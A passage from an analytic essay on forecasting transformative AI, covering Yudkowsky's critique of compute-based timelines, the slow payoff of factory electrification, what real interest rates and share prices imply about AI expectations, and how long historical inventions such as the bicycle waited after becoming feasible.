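where V is the value of the invention, λ the share the inventor keeps, r the cost of research, and K the probability the inventor gives to that value being realised. Suppose a combination of two technologies would be worth $100 million, the inventor would keep 30 per cent, and the research would cost $10 million. Someone who understands both fields well enough to be sure of it expects to make $20 million. Someone who knows only one field, and gives the combination a one-in-five chance, expects to lose $4 million and doesn't try.

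Bresnahan adds that the first product on the market makes the possibilities much easier for others to see. Something like this happened in research after the maser, when several groups raced to do the same with visible light. Theodore Maiman built a working laser in 1960. A forecaster extrapolating trends in the late 1950s might have predicted the date of the laser reasonably well, but it is hard to see which trend would have given the date of the maser.

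### When a new method changes the requirement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, applies a similar argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) to forecasts that take their compute requirement from biology. The essay is an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Cotra's report. Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. He says forecasters have a good graph of available compute but no comparable graph of knowledge, and know almost nothing about how knowledge changes the amount of compute needed.

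According to Yudkowsky, Moravec's 1988 book predicted that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second, Moravec's estimate for the brain, by about 2010. They reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra would answer that Moravec overlooked the compute needed for training. Yudkowsky replies that this wasn't an obvious mistake in 1988, because most AI programs then did not have a huge separate training phase. The field later moved to a method that used compute differently, and Yudkowsky expected it to move again.

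In compute-threshold forecasts, a new method changes the compute required. At Cotra's growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, a method that cuts the requirement a thousandfold brings the date forward by seven and a half years, and a millionfold cut brings it forward by fifteen. Cotra included better methods as a gradual improvement, which Yudkowsky thinks misrepresents how AI has advanced. He calculates that, at the rate of improvement she assumed, methods became about fifty times better between 2006 and 2021. If so, a researcher with fifty times the compute should have been able to match the AI of 2021 using only the methods of 2006. He finds that absurd, because researchers then had no good way to turn more compute into better results. In Netflix's film-recommendation contest, the winning entry of 2007 averaged 107 separate models, since training one much bigger model would not have helped.

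He also compares compute with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year computers could draw 20 watts. Machines and brains use energy too differently for the comparison to help, and he thinks the same is true of compute.

The argument so far supports uncertainty about the date, yet Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He declined to name a year but said that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about Cotra's report, mentions that Yudkowsky once gave even odds on 2030 in a bet, though not entirely seriously.

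His reason is that errors about knowledge are likely to run in one direction. Researchers rarely forget how to do things, and they look for the cheapest way to get a result, so the compute required should fall over time. He thinks it could fall a long way because the brain is far from the most efficient possible design. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another in the same time. He imagines a scale from the compute evolution used to produce brains down to the compute one brain uses. Someone who knew nothing about minds might have to repeat evolution. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by small corrections, had already moved the estimate about ten orders of magnitude towards the single brain. At Cotra's growth rate, compute would take 25 years to grow by that much, and he expected the estimate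 to move further.

In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy objects that Yudkowsky can't call the estimate both meaningless and too high. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection has some justice, then makes two separate claims, that the biological estimate tells us very little and that his own picture of AI, which doesn't use it, gives earlier dates. These claims are consistent, but they make his shorter forecast a matter of personal judgement, which had failed before when, as a teenager in 1999, he forecast superhuman AI for 2020. He seems to have been right that Cotra's date was too late, since Astral Codex Ten no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible, but that doesn't show he was right about the cause of the error.

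The best reply to Yudkowsky is a comment under his essay. The commenter points out that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI has grown by only a few, so compute is the more likely source of most of the progress. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments and makes it worthwhile to develop methods that would once have needed too much compute. If the knowledge comes largely from having more compute, a graph of compute is a better guide to the date than Yudkowsky allows.

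### Learning to use an invention

Knowledge can also be missing after an invention works. In *Computer and Dynamo*, Paul David compared the computer with the electric generator to explain why rapid innovation in computing had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s. Factories had gone through something similar when they switched from steam to electricity.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam-powered factory worked. A central engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

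Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. For years, owners who switched to electricity mostly just replaced the engine with a motor. In 1895, one motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts and belts. Factories took decades to reach an arrangement that made full use of electricity.

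| Arrangement | How power reached the machines | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Line shaft drive | A motor turned the existing long shafts | From the 1880s, uncommon by the end of the First World War |
| Group drive | Each group of machines had a motor and a short shaft | From the 1890s, still popular until the 1920s |
| Unit drive | Each machine had its own motor | Spread in the 1920s |

Unit drive saved some energy, but its main benefit was letting engineers redesign the factory. Without heavy shafts to support, buildings could be lighter and single-storey, and machines could stand in the order that materials passed through them. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Over the same decade, American manufacturers' output relative to the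 labour and capital they used grew by more than 5 per cent a year, after three decades of growth below 1 per cent. The surge came about forty years after the first factory motor.

Ignorance caused only part of the delay. David and Wright attribute most of it to old factories that still worked well enough to make replacing them unprofitable. Electricity prices fell substantially only from about the middle of the First World War, partly because power companies escaped local regulation and built large regional networks. The end of mass immigration also made labour more expensive and led employers to use it differently, which contributed to the surge.

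Since the definition of transformative AI requires an economic effect, a delay like this could make a forecast decades too early even if it dated the first capable system correctly. AI that can do research might shorten the delay by working out how to reorganise the businesses that use it. It could test new procedures in simulation, write the software they need, and pass what it learned in one firm to thousands of others. But this would speed up only the learning. If learning took up half of a forty-year delay and AI made it ten times faster, the delay would still be 22 years. AI may also be unable to speed up some of the learning, because a factory has to run for a while before anyone can tell whether a new layout works.

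The other causes of delay might shrink too. Factory owners in 1900 kept old steam engines because motors offered only a modest saving. If AI cut costs by 90 per cent, owners would scrap working equipment much sooner, and new firms without old equipment could undercut those that kept theirs. Regulation and power station construction would be harder to speed up. Factory electrification is therefore good evidence that such delays can be long, but weak evidence about how long this one will be.

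### Forecasting from what is missing

Someone who thinks missing knowledge sets the date should give a wide range of dates and watch unsolved problems closely. Watching them would have given only about a year's warning of the airplane, because the work on control didn't show that flight was near until late 1902. Yudkowsky therefore advises people to plan on no more than about two years' warning of human-level AI.

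Being unsure what knowledge is missing is a reason to take both early and late dates more seriously, and doesn't by itself justify a late forecast. Yudkowsky imagines a forecaster so uncertain that he puts the median for human-level AI 50,000 years away. That forecast implies about 99 per cent confidence that AI won't arrive in the next thousand years, even though it sounds modest.

The great weakness of this view is that it can explain any date afterwards, since a late invention can always be put down to missing knowledge and an early one to knowledge that was already there. For example, the explanation for ether's three-century gap is roughly that nobody made the connection, and the main evidence for that is the gap itself. Mokyr admits that his theory can't predict what knowledge will appear, and that hindsight makes the inventions we got seem more likely than the ones we didn't.

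Mokyr does make one testable prediction, that techniques resting on little understanding tend to become dead ends. Nicolas Appert worked out how to can food in 1795 without knowing about bacteria, so canners overcooked food for most of the next century. Deep learning looks like a counterexample, because large neural networks have kept improving even though researchers only partly understand why they work so well. Mokyr could reply that the known relationships between a network's size, its data and its performance count as useful knowledge. But if any helpful regularity counts, we may be able to tell how much understanding a technique rested on only by seeing how far it went.

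The view becomes much more useful when someone says in advance what is missing and what AI will be unable to do without it. Yudkowsky partly did this in 2021, when he suspected that the design behind the language model GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained by the methods of the time, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Evidence can count against this claim, but judging it requires working out how much of later models' improvement came from more compute and how much came from new methods.

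## The view that markets see profitable technologies coming

Besides looking at what inventors need, such as compute or missing ideas, forecasters can look at what inventors and their backers hope to earn. If a profitable technology is coming, some people will spend money to develop it first and others will trade on what they expect, so spending and prices should change before it arrives.

In his 1966 book *Invention and Economic Growth*, the economist Jacob Schmookler gave the best-known evidence that inventors follow profit. He compared patents with investment in American railways and several other industries over roughly a century. When railways bought more equipment, inventors patented more railway equipment, usually a little later. Industries that invested more attracted more patents, roughly in proportion. Even the horseshoe, an ancient device, attracted more and more patents until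 about 1900, when engines began to replace horses and inventors lost interest.

Causation in these patterns could partly run the other way, since a good invention gives an industry a reason to invest. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn avoided this problem in 2004 by studying medicines. As the American population aged, the market for each kind of drug grew or shrank in ways drug companies could foresee but had not caused. More new drugs appeared in the categories whose markets were growing.

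The main objection, which the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg raised against Schmookler in the 1970s, is that people wanted many things for centuries before anyone could supply them. Surgical patients wanted relief from pain long before 1842, and people dreamed of flying long before 1903. The patents Schmookler studied were also mostly for improvements to things that already existed. Sales can't be used to measure demand for something that doesn't exist yet. Railways couldn't buy equipment before there were railways, and aeroplane sales were zero in 1895 regardless of how many people wanted one.

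Demand therefore seems to affect how long a feasible invention waits to be made more than when it becomes feasible. It draws people to a problem once they think they can solve it, but it doesn't supply missing pieces such as the theory of control and the light engine that the airplane needed. Schmookler's argument that demand drives invention fits AI better than it fits the airplane, because a company that expects large profits from AI can buy more compute, whereas nobody in 1900 could have bought what the Wright brothers were missing.

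### From profits to prices

Market prices can help a forecaster if investors see an invention coming, even if demand didn't cause it. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues this in an interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors. Knowledge about the future of AI is scattered among engineers, customers, chip suppliers and many others. Anyone who knows something that prices don't yet reflect can make money by trading on it, and the trade moves the price. By contrast, someone who answers a survey loses nothing by being wrong and may not have thought about the question recently.

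The ideal price would come from a market in which people bet on when transformative AI arrives. Halperin complains that no good long-term market like this exists. Metaculus, a popular forecasting site, averages predictions from users who don't stand to lose money. The best real market he knew of let people bet on whether AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030, which is a much narrower question.

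Ordinary markets do look far ahead. In another interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discusses a February 2026 essay by the firm Citrini about a hypothetical 2028 economy in which AI had replaced so many office workers that spending collapsed. Share prices fell soon after the essay spread, and some people blamed the essay. Halperin takes this as a sign of how forward-looking markets are, though he didn't think the essay's economics were coherent. If he is right about both, the episode also shows that a vivid but mistaken story can move prices, which makes it harder to infer information from them.

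### Why AI should raise interest rates

In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using the real interest rate instead. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead soon. Either belief leaves less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay higher interest.

The argument follows from comparing spending a dollar now with lending it. If someone lends a dollar for t years at a real interest rate r, compounded continuously, they get back e^(rt) dollars after inflation. Working out what that money is worth to the lender today takes three adjustments.

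The lender is impatient, which multiplies the value by e^(−ρt), where ρ is the rate of impatience. Humanity may not survive to spend the money. If the yearly risk of extinction is δ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−δt). The lender will also probably be richer by then, and an extra dollar matters less to a rich person. If consumption grows at a rate g, it will be e^(gt) times as large after t years. Economists usually assume that this multiplies the value of an extra dollar by e^(−γgt), where γ measures how fast that value falls as consumption rises. Someone twice as rich gets half as much from an extra dollar when γ is 1, and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

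If lending was worth more than spending, people would lend more and the interest rate would fall. If it was worth less, they would lend less and the rate would rise. The rate settles where the two are equal:

e^(rt) × e^(−ρt) × e^(−δt) × e^(−γgt) = 1

which gives

r = ρ + δ + γg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, and usually count the risk of death as part of impatience. Good AI raises g and catastrophic AI raises δ, so both raise r. In Chow and colleagues' example, impatience is 1 per cent, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction. Growth of 2 per cent a year then gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. No real rate in their data ever exceeded 5 per cent.

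*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of the argument, defines transformative AI more narrowly than most people do. Good transformative AI must make world output grow by more than 30 per cent a year, and the bad kind must cause human extinction. This definition excludes AI that doubled the growth rate for fifty years, even though that would be a historic event.

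The 2026 version of the paper still makes the basic claim. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite it for the argument that either rapid growth or an existential threat from AI would raise long-term real interest rates.

### Growth and interest rates across countries

Economists have disagreed about whether growth and real interest rates move together, partly because real rates are hard to measure. Most bonds pay a fixed sum of money, so researchers have to subtract the inflation investors expected from the interest rate to get the real rate. Many earlier studies estimated expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, American inflation over the previous year was 3.7 per cent, but professional forecasters expected 2.7 per cent over the next. Using past inflation instead of the forecast would have made the estimated real rate one percentage point lower.

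Chow and colleagues avoided the problem where they could by using bonds whose payments rise with inflation. They found such bonds in 14 countries, with data going back to 1985 in Britain but only to the late 1990s in the United States. They also calculated real rates for a larger group of countries by subtracting professional forecasts of inflation over the next ten years from the yields on ordinary bonds. They then subtracted an estimate of each government's default risk. The forecasts of inflation and economic growth came from a survey covering 89 countries.

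They asked whether a country's real interest rate rose when forecasters became more optimistic about its growth over the next ten years. The table shows how much the 10-year real rate rose when expected growth rose by one point.

| What they compared | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels at the same date | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
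| Changes over two years | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |

Each pair of numbers has one estimate based on expected consumption growth and one based on expected GDP growth. The estimates are all positive and average about 0.5. If the Ramsey rule were the whole explanation, γ would be about 0.5.

They also found that in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates, measured by yields on inflation-linked bonds, tended to be followed by faster growth over the next ten years. The same was true over 15 and 20 years in the United States and Britain, the only two of the four with enough data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because thirty years of data contain only three ten-year periods that don't overlap, and the four economies tend to grow together.

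The results support the direction of the effect much better than its size. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. To limit data errors, Chow and colleagues also left out cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though they report that the results mostly hold with those cases included. Their evidence therefore comes from small changes, while their AI scenario involves a change of 28 percentage points. They argue that such a large shock would outweigh everything else that affects rates. That seems plausible if investors are sure the shock is coming, but there is no comparable case to test it on.

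The growth forecasts may be unreliable too. In other work on survey forecasts from 89 countries, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term forecasts overreact more than short-term ones. If forecasters revise their views too much and bond investors don't, the table understates how strongly real rates respond to changes in investors' beliefs. The 2023 draft planned a causal test using announcements of new patents, but left it unfinished. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports that the June 2026 version still finds that medium-term real rates correlate with both expected and actual growth across countries.

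There is much less evidence about extinction risk, because nobody has a record of how it has changed. The best studies are of people who learned that they would live longer or die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies suggest that people who expect to die early invest less in their future, but they don't show that bond investors respond to a risk that everybody shares.

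### How much a chance of AI moves a yield

Because investors are not certain when AI will transform the economy, we need to work out how much a given probability of it should raise the interest rate. Our example is a bond that pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years and nothing before then. As before, impatience is 1 per cent, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction. Growth is 2 per cent a year until year 15, then either stays there or jumps to 30 per cent until the bond pays out.

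Without the jump, impatience adds up to 0.30 over the 30 years and growth to 0.60, so the bond's price today is e^(−0.9), or 40.7 cents. With the jump, growth adds up to 0.30 in the first 15 years and 4.50 in the next 15. Including impatience, the total is 5.1, so the price is e^(−5.1), or 0.6 cents. The price is so low because the bond's owner will be more than 120 times richer than today, and an extra dollar will be worth very little to them.

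If the chance of the jump is p, the price is the average of the two:

price = (1 − p) × e^(−0.9) + p × e^(−5.1)

and the yearly yield is −log(price) / 30, using the natural logarithm.

| Chance of the jump | Price of the bond | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.7 cents | 3.00% |
| 10% | 36.7 cents | 3.35% |
| 25% | 30.6 cents | 3.94% |
| 50% | 20.6 cents | 5.26% |
| 90% | 4.6 cents | 10.25% |
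| 100% | 0.6 cents | 17.00% |

A 50 per cent chance of the jump raises the yield by much less than half the rise that certainty would cause. Investors average the bond's value across the two futures, and nearly all of that value comes from the future without the jump. A 10 per cent chance therefore takes about 10 per cent off the price, which, spread over 30 years, adds only about a third of a percentage point to the annual yield.

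A more extreme boom would hardly change this. Even if growth after year 15 were infinite, a 10 per cent chance of it would lower the price by exactly 10 per cent, since a bond can't be worth less than nothing. A 50 per cent chance of extinction within the 30 years would produce a yield of 5.31 per cent, almost the same as a 50 per cent chance of the boom. So we could infer from a high yield that investors expect something enormous, but not whether they expect it to be good.

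The signal is also weak with a smaller γ. With γ at 0.5, close to the cross-country estimate, a jump that was certain to happen would add 7 percentage points instead of 14, and a 10 per cent chance of one would add only about 0.3 points.

Long-term yields are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of transformative AI soon, but they do little to rule out that investors give it a modest chance. Shorter bonds are a better test of whether investors expect it very early. If the jump came in year 5, a 50 per cent chance of it would raise the yield on a 10-year bond from 3 per cent to 7.7 per cent. Comparing bonds of different lengths also helps. In the original example, the 15-year yield stays at 3 per cent whatever the chance of a jump, because the bond matures before the jump would happen. With a 10 per cent chance, the interest rate implied for the following 15 years rises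 to 3.7 per cent. That gap of 0.7 percentage points is about twice the change in the 30-year yield.

### What actual yields rule out

Real yields were low when Chow and colleagues wrote their post. The American 30-year real yield ended 2022 at 1.6 per cent, after averaging 0.7 per cent over the year. In autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4 per cent, so its buyers accepted a guaranteed loss after inflation. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were decisively rejecting the prospect of transformative AI within ten years and did not give it a high probability within 30 to 50 years. They added that the market could be wrong, and called their argument one of several models a forecaster should consider.

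The 30-year real yield had reached 2.75 per cent by 31 March 2026. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that this was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but he still thought it far too low if investors expected 30 per cent growth with any confidence. He thinks the rise in long-term rates since the pandemic was probably due to central banks fighting inflation. He also says rates would be a poor guide to growth of 5 per cent, even though such growth would be astounding for a rich economy.

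Yields rose from 1.6 to 2.75 per cent. Starting from the worked example's 3 per cent, a rise that large (1.15 percentage points) would correspond to about a 30 per cent chance of the jump. But if central banks caused the whole rise, it is no evidence about AI. A forecaster who can't separate the two causes can't tell whether investors have ignored AI or give it nearly a one-in-three chance of transforming the economy within the life of the bond. Either way, investors don't share the view, common in San Francisco, that explosive growth is the likely outcome within a few years.

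AI could also raise interest rates through borrowing. Halperin mentions that Meta issued a bond of about $27 billion to help pay for data centres, and he thinks such borrowing is probably pushing rates up already. But companies borrow because they expect AI to be profitable, and it can be very profitable without changing the economy's growth rate. A rise in rates caused by data centres is therefore only indirect evidence that AI will transform the economy.

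### Where the reasoning could fail

Uncertainty can cancel out the effect of faster growth. If growth varies around an average g in the way economists usually assume, with variance v, the rule becomes

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v

The new term is negative because people save more when they might end up poor. Suppose γ is 2 and AI raises expected growth by 2 percentage points, which adds 4 points to the interest rate. If AI also makes yearly growth less predictable, raising its standard deviation from zero to 15 points, the new term subtracts 4.5 points and the rate falls. The worked example avoided this problem because nobody in it ended up poorer.

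Fear of a disaster that would destroy most of the economy but leave survivors also tends to lower real rates, because a safe bond would be very valuable to those survivors. The claim that bad AI raises rates applies only to outcomes in which nobody is left to collect or money no longer matters.

The effect on interest rates also depends on who gets rich. If AI makes a few people wealthy and leaves everybody else worried about their jobs, most people will want to save more, which would push rates down. Chow and colleagues answer that investors influence prices in proportion to their wealth, so the winners' wish to spend sooner would dominate. They also doubt that an economy could grow at 30 per cent a year without most people benefiting. Other economists are less sure, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which AI lowers rates while speeding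 up growth.

Another objection, raised in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) on the same economics blog, is that economic growth can consist of different things. The Ramsey rule assumes that an extra dollar matters less as people get richer, which is reasonable if growth means more of the same food, clothes and furniture. But if AI produces a treatment that adds thirty healthy years to life, someone who expects it in 2045 has a strong reason to save for it now. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep an extra dollar valuable enough that real rates would not rise at all. The same could happen if people care only about how much they have compared with their neighbours. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases, so low yields would be better evidence against catastrophe than against abundance.

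### Bonds against shares

Chow and colleagues think share prices are harder to interpret than government bonds as a source of news about AI. If AI kills everyone, AI companies' shares become worthless, so fear of that outcome lowers their price even as hope of profits raises it. A company that builds transformative AI may also not keep the profits. OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time, and a government might take over a company with that much power. That company may also not have publicly traded shares.

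Their most surprising argument is that faster growth could make shares cheaper. A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at the interest rate. If dividends grow as fast as the economy, and leaving aside the extra return that investors want for taking risks,

price / yearly dividend = 1 / (r − g) = 1 / (ρ + δ + (γ − 1)g)

Faster growth increases dividends but also raises the rate at which investors discount them. The two effects cancel when γ is 1. Faster growth raises share prices when γ is below 1 and lowers them when it is above 1. For example, when γ is 2 and impatience is 1 per cent, a share costs about 33 times its yearly dividend if growth is 2 per cent, but only about 3 times if growth is 30 per cent. Economists commonly use values of γ from 0.5 to 5, and one study of mortgages implies a value of 10, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Chow and colleagues' cross-country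 estimate is about 0.5, which would make share prices rise.

Andrews and Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell around major AI releases, prefer bonds to shares for a related reason. A safe bond pays a fixed amount on a set date, so its price changes only when investors change how much they value money at that date. A share's price also changes when investors revise the dividends they expect.

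But chip shares responded to AI much sooner and much more strongly than bonds did. Nvidia, whose chips several leading AI companies use, more than tripled in value in 2023, which was an early sign that investors took AI seriously. The 30-year real yield rose by little more than a percentage point in over three years. The objection that the winner may be a private company is also weaker for chips, because private AI companies buy them from publicly traded companies. Comparing Nvidia with the rest of the stock market removes much of the problem with interest rates, which affect all shares.

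Chip share prices and long-term bond prices probably reflect different expectations. Nvidia's shares can triple because investors expect it to sell three times as many chips over the next few years, even if AI never adds a percentage point to economic growth. Chip shares are a better guide than long-term bonds to the spread of a useful product, though bonds are in principle a better guide to AI's effect on the wider economy. Since compute forecasts depend on how much developers will spend, chip share prices may be more useful for predicting when AI will gain a capability than when it will transform the economy.

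### Betting against the market

If bond yields are too low, someone should be able to profit from the mistake. Chow and colleagues estimated that if markets were wrong about AI, investors could easily make $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone. A person who expected transformative AI soon could borrow cheaply and spend the money now, or bet that real rates would rise. Few people seemed to be doing this on a large scale, which is part of the case for trusting the market.

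The bet is harder than it sounds. The trader would borrow a long-term bond, sell it and hope to buy it back more cheaply, because bond prices fall when yields rise. If the yield on the 30-year bond in the example rose from 3 to 5.26 per cent, its price would halve and the trader would make a large profit. If the yield fell to 2 per cent, the price would rise by 35 per cent. A trader who had put up only a fifth of the bond's value as security would lose all of that security, even if AI transformed the economy when the trader expected.

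Yields often move that much for other reasons. The American 30-year real rate rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6 per cent by the end of the year, enough to cut the price of a 30-year bond by more than a third. Someone who had bet that spring that AI would push rates up would have made a large profit because of inflation. Such swings also make it hard for traders to learn from their results, or to convince clients that a loss was bad luck.

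Timing is also a problem. The bet pays off when other investors change their minds, which may not happen until AI's effects are obvious. If AI then causes extinction, the trader has little time to enjoy the money. If it makes everyone rich, the money is worth much less to the trader than it would be today. Borrowing to spend now avoids the wait, but banks that don't expect a boom will lend only against a person's current income and property.

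People who expect good AI soon can also make a more attractive bet by buying shares in the companies that would supply it. Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are already putting tens of billions of dollars and their careers into AI. Their money goes mostly into companies and data centres, so the investors with the strongest views about AI may be doing little to correct the price of 30-year bonds.

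## How long inventions waited once they were possible

The three views about what sets the date of an invention predict different waits between when it becomes possible and when it appears. If the last physical input sets the date, inventions should follow that input within a few years. If knowledge sets it, usable materials should often be available for decades before the invention. If profit sets it, valuable inventions should come quickly and the rest may wait. We can't use single cases to decide between these views, because anyone can find an invention that came quickly or slowly. A fair test needs a long list of inventions chosen without regard to how long they took to appear.

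### Dating 166 inventions

In 2026, Brian Potter used Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, to estimate when each of 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 first became possible. The model gave dates for 166 of them. Potter, who published the work in his newsletter, Construction Physics, had apparently compiled the list for *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) from a Wikipedia timeline of inventions that had a profound and lasting effect on history.

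Potter asked the model when a hypothetical team could have built each invention in five years. The model produced two dates for each: an "earliest plausible" date, roughly when such a team might have succeeded, and a "straightforward" date, when it should have succeeded without great difficulty. Potter ran checks on the answers and published the full prompt and output for every invention, so readers can dispute individual dates.

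About 90 per cent of the inventions appeared within 50 years of the straightforward date, and more than half appeared within ten. About 17 took longer, mostly older inventions. Waits were shorter after 1900. They also differed by field and by type of bottleneck, though dividing 166 inventions into so many groups leaves few in each. Counting from the straightforward date makes waits look shorter, because it leaves out any years between the two dates.

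The economist Alex Tabarrok uses "ideas behind their time" for things people could have discovered much earlier than they did. In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, he finds Potter's results reassuring because most useful technologies seem to arrive soon after they become possible. He names five exceptions. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, while canning and the Jacquard loom, which used punched cards to weave patterns, came fairly late.

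None of those five uses electricity. Electrical inventions could not have waited as long, because the battery dates from about 1800. An invention of 1850 that needed a battery could have waited 50 years at most, and an invention of 1960 that needed transistors only about 12. Part of the fall in waits after 1900 may therefore be due to inventions using newer parts rather than to inventors becoming quicker.

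The five-year allowance also affects what counts as waiting, because it lets the team do its own research. Tabarrok dates the earliest feasible airplane to the late 1880s because engines had enough power for their weight by about 1880. The time people took to learn how to control an aircraft therefore counts as part of the wait. The short waits suggest that people usually gained such knowledge fairly soon, but they don't show that it was unimportant.

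Hindsight is a bigger problem. A language model's training data includes when each invention appeared and how historians explain it, and historians often explain an invention by something that came shortly before. This could make the waits look short even if they weren't. The model still estimated long waits for some inventions, which suggests that it did more than justify the actual dates, but writers had already described some of these inventions, including anaesthesia, as late. Human experts have the same difficulty. Anyone who thinks the airplane wasn't possible until people knew how to control it in flight, as the Wrights' records suggest, would date its feasibility about fifteen years later than Tabarrok does.

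### The bicycle

Long waits are the best place to look for requirements that historians have missed. In his Roots of Progress essay on evidence, Crawford sets a high standard for both sides of an argument over whether an invention could have come sooner. Someone who claims that it had to wait for a particular technology should show that people badly wanted the invention, that earlier attempts worked but fell measurably short, and that the new technology made up the shortfall. Someone who claims that it could have come much earlier has to rule out every part, material and manufacturing process as the cause of the delay.

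The bicycle looks overdue because it is a simple machine that needed no science. Crawford (2019) traced its development through several steps.

| Step | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Carriage powered by its passengers | Described in the early 1400s, built by 1774 | Ropes, gears or treadles driving four wheels |
| Running machine | 1817 | Two wheels in line, pushed along with the feet |
| Pedals | By the 1860s | Cranks on the front wheel |
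| High-wheeled bicycle | About 1870 | Metal frame, wire spokes, solid rubber tyres |
| Safety bicycle | 1885 | Chain drive and wheels of about equal size |
| Pneumatic tyres | 1888 | Air-filled rubber |

For centuries, inventors tried to build horseless carriages. One reached six miles an hour in 1774, and another went the dozen miles from Paris to Versailles, but they were presumably too big and heavy to be useful. Karl von Drais, a forestry official in Baden with time to tinker, also started with a four-wheeled machine in 1813. Four years later he built a two-wheeled one that could go 12 miles an hour. It became a fad in 1818 and 1819 but then lost popularity, partly because riders annoyed pedestrians.

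Each step has its own feasibility date, so how long the bicycle waited depends on which bicycle you mean. The safety bicycle meets Crawford's standard for a real requirement fairly well. Riders wanted a bicycle badly enough to put up with the high-wheeler, which threw them over the front if they stopped suddenly. Builders had been trying to separate the pedals from the wheel since the 1870s. Crawford thinks it plausible that they needed small, light, precise chains and gears at a reasonable price, and that belts or levers would not have worked. The wait after about 1870 was then at most fifteen years, an ordinary delay.

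The timing of Drais's running machine is harder to explain. Crawford originally wondered why the clockmakers of the 1300s, or even the Romans, hadn't built one. The brass bearings it reportedly used might explain the delay. If a running machine with plain axles is too stiff to ride, the wait began only when craftsmen could make good bearings. A replica built with medieval tools would largely settle the question.

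Bearings also show how easily a result of an invention can be mistaken for a requirement. engineerguy, an educational website, credits the demand for bicycles with creating the industry that made bearings available for all sorts of machines by 1900. A historian who noticed that cheap bearings and cheap bicycles appeared together could conclude that the bearings came first.

Bearings can't explain why pedals took so long to appear, since cranks had turned grindstones for centuries. The earliest claim to have added pedals to the running machine is disputed and dates to 1839, at least 20 years after the machine was invented. It took over 40 years from that invention for pedalled machines to become common enough to start an industry. The most likely explanation is that the fad for running machines had ended and few people were working on the problem.

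Crawford has since changed his mind about the bicycle. In 2019 he thought the deepest causes of the delay were economic and cultural, including how few people had the money and leisure to invent. In a later essay, *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, he says that materials, manufacturing, market size and the ordinary slowness of invention explain the delay well enough. He considers waits of several decades normal for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and waits of centuries normal before that. He couldn't immediately think of any gap that his model failed to explain.

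One reader commented that the model doesn't seem falsifiable. The flying shuttle supports the complaint, because calling its wait of thousands of years normal doesn't explain the delay. John Kay invented the device in 1733 by adding some wood and string to the loom, after weavers had used ordinary shuttles for about 5,000 years. Weaving wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages, and the historian Anton Howes found no technical, economic, legal or social barrier to making the device earlier.

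But some inventions that seem late did have a hidden requirement. Crawford wondered why navies didn't signal with flags until the late 1700s, then learned from Howes that sailors needed telescopes to read the flags at a distance. Tabarrok has found that when people look closely at an idea that seems behind its time, they often find something it had to wait for, and only rarely find that it could have come much earlier.

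### Anaesthesia

Anaesthesia, which surgeons took up decades after Davy suggested it, seems to be one of the rare cases. Surgeons could have used either nitrous oxide (laughing gas) or ether, so there are two sets of requirements to check.

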